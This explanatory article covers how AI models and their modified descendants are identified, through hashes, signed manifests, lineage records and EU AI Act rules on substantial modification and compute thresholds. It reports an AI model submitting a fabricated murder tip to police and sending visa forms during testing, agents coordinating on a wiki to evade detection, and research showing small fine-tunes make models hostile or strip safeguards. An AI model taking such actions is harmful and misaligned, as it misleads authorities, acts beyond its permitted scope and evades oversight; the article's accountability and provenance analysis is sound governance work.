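# Identifying AI systems and their versions: registers, hashes, fingerprints and the problem of modified models

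## What is being identified when people ask which AI did something?

AI identification means establishing which AI system produced an output or took an action, which version was running, and which person or organisation is responsible for it. It borrows from product registration, software security and forensics. Its tools include hashes (short values computed from a file, which change if any bit of it changes), digital signatures, fingerprints (traits of a model meant to stay recognisable after someone modifies it), credentials for software agents, and public registers. The subject became more pressing once companies enabled AI models to send email, buy things, run code and fill in forms on other people's websites.

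On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was the department's site for tips on open cases. The model filled in the form as a witness who remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news account of the case, adds that the model left the name and contact fields empty, and that its instructions forbade purchases, logins and "anything destructive" but not form submissions.

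The tip went to spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, during what Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes as a review of the company's own test logs. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to the timeline in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), which is 81 days after the tip was submitted. Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Officers searched their records and found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it.

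Nothing in the published description of the tip would have led an investigator to Claude. The form contained a few sentences of plausible English and some blanks. The website may have logged an IP address, the network address a request comes from, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that IP addresses may not reliably identify a particular running agent. Only Anthropic's logs connected the tip to the police with Claude, and the connection could be made because Anthropic kept transcripts, read them and disclosed what it found.

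Reading the transcripts is a large job even for the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concerns separate break-ins during security tests, describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set that contained a fourth incident, and the company then widened the search to about 481 million. Outsiders have far less information. When thousands of agents turned up on an abandoned German wiki, trading answers to a timed test, Axios could describe them only as "believed to be OpenAI's" in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

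### What an investigator would want to know

Someone starting from the Philadelphia tip, with no call from Anthropic, would have had these questions:

- Did a person write this, or an AI system?
- If an AI system, which model was it, and which version?
- Had anyone altered the model since its developer released it?
- What instructions and tools did it have?
- Which run of the system was this, and what else did that run do?
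- Who was operating it, and for whom?
- Is the same thing still running somewhere else?

Anthropic could answer all of these questions because it had trained the model, written the instructions, run the test and kept the logs. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a more common arrangement. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third sells a product containing it and a fourth uses the product, so each holds part of the answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, reduce the investigator's problem to finding out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting.

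### How one model becomes several

A model is physically a file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly or change it.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data, which changes some or all of the weights. It can teach a model the vocabulary of a trade or remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to protect open models against harmful modification. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. This changes nearly all the stored numbers, but the model usually behaves much as before. Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another without copying any weights, so a customer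 who has seen only a model's answers can attempt it.

The sections that follow all use one invented example. A laboratory releases Alder-8B, an open model, meaning that anyone may download its 8 billion weights. An insurance company fine-tunes it on claims correspondence and publishes the result as Alder-Claims. A hobbyist quantizes Alder-Claims from 16 bits per weight to 4, which shrinks the file from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, and uploads the copy as claims-mini. A chain of car repair shops downloads claims-mini and uses it to build an agent that files insurance claims for customers. The agent then files a claim for a collision that never happened.

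"Which AI did that?" now has several correct answers.

| Level | What the word refers to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers themselves, wherever a copy sits | The contents of the claims-mini file, on the hobbyist's page and the repair chain's server alike |
| Model version | One fixed set of weights, released or deployed under a name or date | Alder-8B as the laboratory published it |
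| Derived model | A model made from another model's weights | Alder-Claims, and claims-mini after it |
| System | A model plus the instructions, tools, memory and software around it | claims-mini with the chain's instructions, customer records and form-filling tool |
| Deployment | One operator's running of a system, with its own settings and users | The system as the repair chain runs it for its branches |
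| Instance | One running use of a system | The session that handled this customer on this evening |
| Agent | An instance that takes actions through tools or online services | The same session, since it can submit claims |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts | The customer, or arguably the repair chain |

The last row is deliberately uncertain. The customer wanted a claim filed and the chain wanted the repair paid for, so a court might well have to decide whose agent the AI was. A technical identifier can't settle that, but a record of who gave which instruction would help.

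People often confuse the other levels. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes checkable identifiers for running instances, notes that a single system such as ChatGPT can run on different models, so a product name is a poor guide to weights. Two systems can also share a model but have different safeguards. The Claude models in Anthropic's security tests ran without the cyber safeguards that the company ships with its released models, so a customer's experience of "Claude" would have been weak evidence about what was running in those tests. According to Chan and colleagues, two instances of one system may also behave differently because of the user's instructions, an attacker's hijacking or a malfunction. They define an instance so narrowly that asking a chatbot to regenerate a reply creates a new one.

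### What identification is for

Accountability asks four jobs of an identifier, and they do not all need the same level.

Tracing responsibility starts from an act and works back to whoever should answer for it. For the false claim, an investigator needs to identify the instance, because only its record shows whether the customer lied to the agent, the repair chain's instructions encouraged invention, or the model made up a collision unprompted. If the model is at fault, the investigator looks next at its suppliers, and the source may be the hobbyist's compression, the insurer's training data or the laboratory. Brown argues that downstream companies need a way to send a problem back to the supplier best placed to fix it. The repair chain cannot do that if it knows its model only by the name on a download page.

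A recall works in the opposite direction, from a model to the people running it. Suppose the insurer discovers that Alder-Claims tends to invent accident dates. It must reach everyone who runs Alder-Claims or anything derived from it, including users of claims-mini, which it has never heard of. Manufacturers of consumer products manage recalls with serial numbers and sales records, but open models spread through mainstream hosting sites and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, through dark-web forums as well. Recalling a model therefore depends on knowing its lineage, the chain of parents and descendants, and the developer may know only the earliest models in that chain.

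An auditor tests Alder-Claims and certifies it for handling claims, and the repair chain puts the certificate on its website. The certificate may not cover claims-mini, because the auditor never tested the 4-bit weights or saw the chain's instructions or form-filling tool. Checking this means comparing the system the auditor tested with the one the chain uses, since a shared model name gives little information about either.

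Identification also makes it possible to pool incidents that share a cause, so that small complaints from different places can be recognised as one problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's cases into four categories, one of which is the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic could group the cases because it held the transcripts. Novaknown relays press reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. A clerk in Washington and a detective in Philadelphia would have had no obvious reason to connect their cases.

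Public databases identify AI systems and incidents inconsistently. In one entry of the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports, the list of implicated systems includes "Large language models", which is a whole technology, Claude Mythos Preview, which is a single model, and a catch-all for Anthropic's models and agents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with machine-written summaries. It has two entries for the German wiki episode, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023.

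### Four tests for an identifier

The sections that follow put every method through the same four tests.

1. *Uniqueness*: does the identifier refer to exactly one thing, at a stated level?
2. *Persistence through change*: does it still work after someone copies, fine-tunes, compresses or merges the model?
3. *Verifiability by an outsider*: can a person who does not trust the operator check that the identifier belongs to the thing in question?
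4. *Connection to a responsible party*: does it lead to someone who has to answer?

Published proposals have similar requirements. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a framework for governing the identities of AI systems inside organisations, would give every agent a unique, persistent identifier and a designated human owner. Verifiability tends to be the hardest requirement to meet. Bengio and colleagues mention a very simple form of identification, in which a model is trained to state its name and version when a user asks who it is. The repair chain could defeat that with one line of instructions telling the agent to give another name. Chan and colleagues also describe an attacker who takes a genuine ID and presents it as belonging to their own instance.

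An identifier can pass these tests to different degrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes methods for tracing a model's origin as informative in many cases, even though people can circumvent them. In the Philadelphia case, the label "Claude Haiku 4.5" passes only in part. It identifies the model, though not the instance that wrote the tip, and it leads directly to a responsible company. However, the police had nothing in their possession to check the label against, and took Anthropic's word for it.

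Aircraft and cars are much easier to identify. A tail number belongs to one aircraft and, as Chan and colleagues observe, links to its incident and maintenance history. A car has a vehicle identification number on its body, and a government register lists its owner. A single number is rarely enough, though. An aircraft sold abroad normally gets a new tail number but keeps its manufacturer's serial number, so investigators use both.

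Much of this success comes from the physical object rather than the numbering scheme. A car is in one place at a time, so if cameras in two cities record the same number plate in the same minute, the police know that somebody has forged a plate. It is normal for two copies of claims-mini to run in two cities at once. Changes to a car are also slow and partial. A garage can replace the engine and leave the numbered body intact, but fine-tuning can shift every weight in a model in an afternoon, and no part of the model is sure to stay the same. An inspector can read the number on a car, while the recipient of a web form sees only text. An airliner also needs runways, fuel and insurance, each of which gives somebody an occasion to check its registration, whereas a 4-gigabyte model file needs only a laptop.

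Uniqueness is hardest to achieve when a file is copied exactly. Any mark inside the claims-mini file is also inside every exact copy of it, so no such mark can distinguish the repair chain's copy from the hobbyist's. Telling them apart requires something outside the file, such as a record of where each copy runs or a secret key that only one operator holds.

Modification causes a different problem, because it is hard for an identifier to be both unique to one model and persistent when that model is changed. A value computed from every bit of claims-mini identifies that exact set of weights, but stops matching if anyone changes even one weight. A trait that all three models inherit from Alder-8B would survive the fine-tuning and the compression, but could not distinguish the three models because they all share it.

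## What does a cryptographic hash of a model prove?

A matching hash proves that two files are the same, bit for bit, so it can show that the file on the repair chain's server is the one the hobbyist uploaded as claims-mini. Any change to a file produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one, so a hash can't show that claims-mini descends from Alder-8B.

SHA-256, the usual choice for model files, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, normally written as 64 letters and digits. The computer pads the end of the file and splits it into 64-byte blocks. It starts with a fixed 256-bit value and mixes in the first block through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and other simple operations on bits. It then mixes the next block into the result, and continues to the end of the file. Alder-8B, at 16 gigabytes, has about 250 million blocks. Each result feeds into the next, so changing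 one bit anywhere in the file changes about half the bits of the final value. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same value, without needing a key or the publisher's help.

Two different files could share a hash, since there are more possible files than possible hashes, but the chance of this by accident is negligible. Ten million files form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, or roughly 2⁴⁶, and each pair has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of matching. The chance of any match among them is therefore about 2⁴⁶ ÷ 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²¹⁰, which is less than one in 10⁶³.

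A forger could try to prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, hoping to swap them later. Finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. For the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, researchers have used shortcuts to build pairs of different files with the same hash. A record of a hash should therefore name the function that produced it.

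### Signing a whole release

A published model is normally a folder. Alder-8B might come as four files of weights, a configuration file, a page of documentation and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises against signing these files separately, because they can drift out of step and users would have to check several signatures. The laboratory would instead do the following:

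1. Compute the hash of each file. It can hash a very large file in portions, so that several processors share the work.
2. List every file name with its hash. This list is the manifest.
3. Put the manifest into a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always give the same manifest. Hashing the manifest itself then gives a single root hash for the whole release.
4. Sign the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the laboratory holds.
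5. Publish the signature as a separate file next to the model.

A customer checks the signature with the laboratory's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The customer then hashes the files on their own disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails. The check works even if the files came from a stranger's server.

The customer still has to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties keys to online accounts. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signer proves control of an account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and the certificate, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. But the signature only ties the model to an account, so if the hobbyist signs claims-mini from a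 throwaway email address, an investigator learns only that address.

A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, but that person may not have made it. The hobbyist could download Alder-8B and sign it unchanged, and the new signature would verify. A signature also doesn't show that a file is safe. In the SolarWinds attack, a backdoor went undetected for months, partly because the software containing it carried a valid certificate (Pearcy, 2025, *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*).

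CoSAI likewise accepts that signing does not guarantee performance or fairness. It also asserts that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This is hard to believe, because if Alder-8B were defective, the laboratory's signature would be good evidence that the file came from the laboratory.

### Why a changed model gets an unrelated hash

| What someone does | Effect on behaviour | Hash of the weights file |
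|---|---|---|
| Copies Alder-8B to another server | None | Same |
| Renames the file | None | Same, though the manifest changes because it lists file names |
| Converts it to another file format | Usually none | Unrelated |
| Runs one more training step | Usually too small to notice | Unrelated |
| Quantizes it from 16 bits to 4 | Usually small | Unrelated |
| Gives the agent new instructions | Possibly large | Same |

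One training step may change billions of Alder-8B's weights by tiny amounts. The new model's hash then differs from the original's in about 128 of its 256 bits, as does the hash of an unrelated file, such as a photograph. Nobody can therefore estimate how similar two models are by comparing their hashes. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which looks for evidence of descent in the weights themselves, rules out hashes for this reason.

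Converting a model to another file format can change its hash even when the weights keep their exact values, because the new file stores them in a different order with a different header. A developer could avoid this by hashing only the weights, in an agreed order. Quantization would still change the hash, because it changes the values of the weights.

A failed match is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated. If the hobbyist wanted to hide where claims-mini came from, changing a single bit would defeat a search by hash. Hashes work well for detecting accidental corruption or an altered file passed off as the original, but they don't help against someone who is happy for the file to look new.

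The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The hash of claims-mini would be the same whether the repair chain told its agent to report only what the customer says or to get the largest payout it can.

### Hashes in current practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described the signature format that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The format works with Sigstore or a company's existing keys. It also accepts bare keys, but a signature made with a bare key shows only that the holder of that key signed.

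The chipmaker NVIDIA reports in CoSAI's guidance that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Pearcy, whose employer HiddenLayer helped develop the format, says that Google was prototyping it in July 2025 for Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. These are early steps given the number of models in circulation. Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing hub, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026).

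Hugging Face gives every saved state of a repository a commit hash, which covers the weights, the documentation, and the author and date of the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation therefore produces a new commit hash, and two people who upload identical copies of claims-mini get different ones. The main use of a commit hash is to specify an exact version. If the repair chain downloads "claims-mini" by name, it may get different files next month, but if it requests a particular commit, it will get the same files for as long as the hobbyist keeps them online.

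Some publishers also give their models a DOI, the kind of permanent link that journals use for articles. A DOI leads to a page about the model and isn't computed from the model file, so it can't show whether someone has replaced the file. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that only a small subset had DOIs, and that people downloaded those models 29 times as much as the others. DOIs may make models more visible and trusted, or the models that have them may already have been popular and well documented.

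Hashes also appear in AI bills of materials, machine-readable lists of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing the components of ordinary software, now have fields for AI. A sample CycloneDX record in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a system for predicting cancer risk. It gives one SHA-256 hash for the whole application and another for the model inside it.

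Official guidance on these lists is recent and fairly loose. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of "minimum elements" that includes a model's hash and the algorithm used to compute it. The elements are voluntary, and a list's author should enter the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model file, as would normally be the case for a company that rents a model over the internet. Lineage has no field of its own. It goes into the model's description with its capabilities and limitations, where software would struggle to follow it.

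Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency* that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum. Their own draft has separate entries for a model's lineage and for a cryptographic identifier of the exact version, since different models can share a name. They call the practice of keeping such lists "nascent", although they know of more than one major contractor that claims to do so internally.

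Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information the public can already find. They used an automatic tool to build a bill of materials from the public page of each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Every document had all the required fields, but these include the document's own serial number, which the tool can supply without any information about the model. The category for documentation such as training details and limitations averaged below 20 per cent.

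Documentation under European rules can also leave the exact model file unidentified. The transparency chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that has a space for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, "where available". A provider that has modified someone else's model lists the original by name and version. If the insurer filled in the form for Alder-Claims, it could write "Alder-8B" without specifying which file it had started from.

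### Records that name a model's parent

A hash can't show which model a modified model came from, but the person who modified it can declare this. They do so by signing a lineage record that contains the new model's hash, its parent's hash and a description of the changes made. CoSAI calls linking these records "signature chaining" and recommends a new signature after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization.

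The insurer's record would contain the hashes of Alder-Claims and Alder-8B, and perhaps a hash of the claims correspondence it used for training. The hobbyist's record would contain the hashes of claims-mini and Alder-Claims, and the compression settings. An investigator with the repair chain's file could hash it, look up the hobbyist's record and follow the parent hashes back to the laboratory. If the insurer were planning a recall, it could search for every record that lists Alder-Claims as a parent. Both searches require somebody to collect the records in one place.

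A signed statement that includes the parent model's hash improves on a line of text reading "based on Alder-Claims". The hash specifies the parent's exact version, and the signature shows who made the statement and makes later edits detectable. A merged model can have several parents, each with its own hash. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems that extend the same idea to datasets, code and settings, joining their hashes into a graph and placing its root hash on a blockchain or similar shared ledger.

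Developers can keep such records as they work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project to train the DeepSeek-V4 models further, writes a manifest at each of five stages, including format conversion and deployment. It keeps one copy of each manifest in a central registry and another with the model files, so that the history moves with them.

The hobbyist can, however, leave the parent out. Claims-mini would then have a valid hash and a valid signature but no recorded ancestry, and neither check would reveal the omission. Declaring a parent is currently voluntary, and *modelDNA* cites a measurement in which more than 60 per cent of Hugging Face models had no documented parentage, though some of those were presumably trained from scratch and had no parent to declare.

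A modifier can also name the wrong parent, perhaps to borrow the reputation of a better-known model. The signature would preserve the false statement. CoSAI says users should decide whose statements to trust, and trust a signer less after a false one. This may work for a company with a reputation to protect, but the hobbyist can open a new account after losing users' trust.

Outsiders can sometimes check a declared step by repeating it. If the hobbyist names the compression software and its exact settings, anyone can run it on Alder-Claims and see whether the output has the same hash as claims-mini. This works when the software gives identical results every time. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because the insurer won't publish its customers' letters, and small differences in how processors order their arithmetic can change the final weights. *Training Leaves Traces* notes that another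 method, proof-of-learning, needs records kept during training, and models already in circulation lack these.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which a neutral training platform, rather than the modifier, makes the record. The platform hashes the starting model and the data, runs the training, hashes the result and signs a bill of materials. The person who ordered the training therefore can't leave the parent model out of the platform's record. However, they can't run their own code, and the prototype handles only certain classification and regression tasks, which excludes a language model like Alder-8B. Someone can still train elsewhere, or alter the finished model and publish it without the record.

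Even an honest company that distils a rented model can't hash the parent model, because it doesn't have the file. It can record the name under which the service sold the model, and the dates.

Even a complete and truthful lineage record covers only the model file. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agent identities, describes a model's hash as a "partial identifier" because all agents started from the same release share it. The proposal therefore gives each agent a separate identifier tied to a private key.

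The company that received the false collision claim is in an even worse position, because it has a completed form but no file to hash. If the repair chain volunteers a hash, the company has to trust that it matches the model that was running at the time. Even if it does, the hash would only narrow the search to everyone running that exact copy of claims-mini. To find the session that filed the claim, the company would still need the repair chain's logs or a credential that the session had presented.

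## When does a changed model count as a new one?

If a model counted as new whenever its hash changed, changing a single bit would be enough. The insurer that fine-tuned Alder-8B would have made hundreds of new models in one afternoon, one for each training step, and no regulator would want to certify them all. Lawmakers and product regulators have drawn the line elsewhere, and their rules differ largely because they serve different purposes.

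| A model counts as new when | Job the rule suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any bit of the file changes | Checking that a certificate covers this exact file | Treats a format conversion as a new model |
| Its behaviour changes | Recalls, and pooling incidents that share a cause | Someone must choose which behaviour to test and how much change matters |
| Its purpose changes | Checking that an auditor tested the system for its present use | Misses changed weights if the purpose stays the same |
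| The modifier used more than a set amount of computing power | Deciding which modifiers must write documentation | Small fine-tunes can change behaviour greatly |
| A different party becomes responsible for it | Tracing an act to someone who has to answer for it | Two identical files can count as different models |

Suppose the insurer recalls Alder-Claims because it invents accident dates. Compression probably left that fault in place, so claims-mini counts as the same model for the recall, even though the two hashes are unrelated. An investigator tracing responsibility would treat them as two models, because the hobbyist released claims-mini and the insurer has never heard of it. An auditor would want to test the 4-bit version before extending a certificate to it.

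### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before putting such a system on the market under its own name, a company (the "provider") must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for accuracy, risk management, human oversight and other matters.

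Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows no change to this definition.

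A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if the same customer continues to use it. Under Article 25, anyone other than the original provider who makes such a modification becomes the system's provider. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but normally has to help the new one with technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. Anyone who puts a new name or trademark on a high-risk system also becomes its provider, even if they make no technical change.

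The test applies to systems, so it can produce a different result from a test on weights. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff reconfigure it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance and performance records, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

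He finds other versions of the case harder. The retailer might retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups of people. Or the retailer might lower the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings page, which would change who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one. Every weight would then be different, but the system could still count as the same one if the vendor had planned for the replacement.

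Planning has this effect because the definition excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) adds that changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

A vendor might, for example, declare that it will retrain its recruitment system every month on new applications, keeping accuracy above one stated level and the gap between men and women below another. After a year, the system would have had twelve new hashes but would still count as the same assessed system. A retraining that broke either limit could count as a substantial modification, since Schnurr reads the exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment.

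The provider therefore has some control over when its system becomes a new one. Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice, because a broad assessment can save the provider and its customers from later assessments. To check whether the certificate covers the system now in use, an outsider also needs the list of planned changes and evidence that each update stayed within it.

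Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he worries about the cost to companies. He generally wants routine updates to be exempt from the rule. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from such an exemption, gave support or input to the series his paper belongs to, but the paper states that the views are his own.

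Another of his examples has no obvious answer under the Act. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses scores from the first to set its alarm thresholds. The scoring system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its own tests and may work less well. Nobody has changed the alarm system, so an investigator who looked only for a new version of it would find nothing.

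The rule is also of limited help for recalls. High-risk systems must be registered in an EU database, but Schnurr finds no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. A provider could stop being responsible for a system without knowing it.

Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

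The repair chain's agent would probably fall outside all of these rules, because filing claims for car repairs is not a listed use. If the chain used claims-mini to rank job applicants instead, it would take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system, even though the hash of the model file would stay the same.

### One third of the original compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. It states that people can modify these into new models, but not when a modifier becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, specify this.

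Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier is someone who changes a model and is neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, the Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

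For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 arises because a model needs about two operations per weight to process a token, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. If the laboratory trained Alder-8B on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation runs as follows:

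1. The original training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. One third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. Each token costs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so a modifier reaches the threshold after 5 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning on the insurer's 10 million tokens of claims correspondence takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one 500,000th of the threshold. The Commission assumes in one of its examples that an A100, a common AI chip, performs 150 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, one chip would finish the insurer's fine-tuning in about 53 minutes and would need about 51 years to reach the threshold. The hobbyist's quantization used no training compute.

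Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of weights, so that number cancels out of the comparison. The rule then depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently.

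The threshold depends on how long the original developer trained the model. The Commission's annex lists one model with 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.5 billion weights and 12 trillion tokens. Someone could train the smaller model on up to 12 trillion more tokens without crossing the threshold, but the larger one on only 4 trillion. It is hard to see why the smaller model should need three times as much new text before it counts as new.

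If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission substitutes a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for originals with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for all others. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP and to be general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. For Alder-8B the substitute threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 700 billion tokens, which is a seventh of the real one. A modifier therefore usually benefits from finding out how much compute the original took. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, which would put the real threshold for Alder-8B between 3.5 and 6.5 trillion tokens.

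### The same change by a different company

None of this applies to the original provider. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large initial training run, and counts everything the provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model. It mentions distillation, quantization and merging as reasons for defining a model so broadly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, also concludes that later training by the original provider never produces a new model.

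If the laboratory trained Alder-8B on another 6 trillion tokens, the Commission would still consider the result the same model. If the insurer did so, it would normally become the provider of a modified model, with duties of its own, even if it started from the same file, used the same data and finished with the same weights as the laboratory. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, who counts as the modifier is open to argument, and the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

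This makes more sense as a rule about duties than as a description of models. The laboratory already has to document Alder-8B and keep the documentation up to date, so its own later training creates no gap in responsibility, whereas the insurer's training could. But an investigator would still need a hash or a dated version, because "the same model" in the Commission's sense may not have the same weights or even behave similarly.

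In most cases, a modifier that crosses the threshold must document its own changes and new training data, but not the whole model again. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

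The guidelines also contain no method for adding up the compute used by successive modifiers. If one company trained Alder-8B on 4 trillion tokens and another trained the result on 4 trillion more, each could be below its threshold, even though together they would have used more than half the original compute.

### What a small fine-tune can do

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

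In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it hostile in general, but not when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting the code, such as a computer security class. The two kinds of fine-tuning used the same flawed code and similar amounts of compute, so a compute threshold at any level would have put both resulting models in the same category.

Removing a model's protections may take even less: Bengio and colleagues cite research that used fewer than 100 examples. The table applies the Commission's formula to datasets of these sizes, assuming 500 tokens per example and Alder-8B as the model.

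| Training run on Alder-8B | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| The insurer's letters | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1/500,000 |
| 6,000 examples | 3 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | About 1/1,700,000 |
| 100 examples | 50,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1/100,000,000 |

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch a fine-tune on 100 harmful examples would also catch almost every harmless fine-tune, including one that teaches a model to write shorter emails.

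The compute threshold is only indicative. The underlying test is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the European Commission's guidelines say should be assessed case by case. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third of the compute. A small company reading that page would reasonably conclude that it had nothing more to check. A fine-tune that makes a model hostile may not meet the underlying test either, since the model can become more dangerous to use without becoming more capable.

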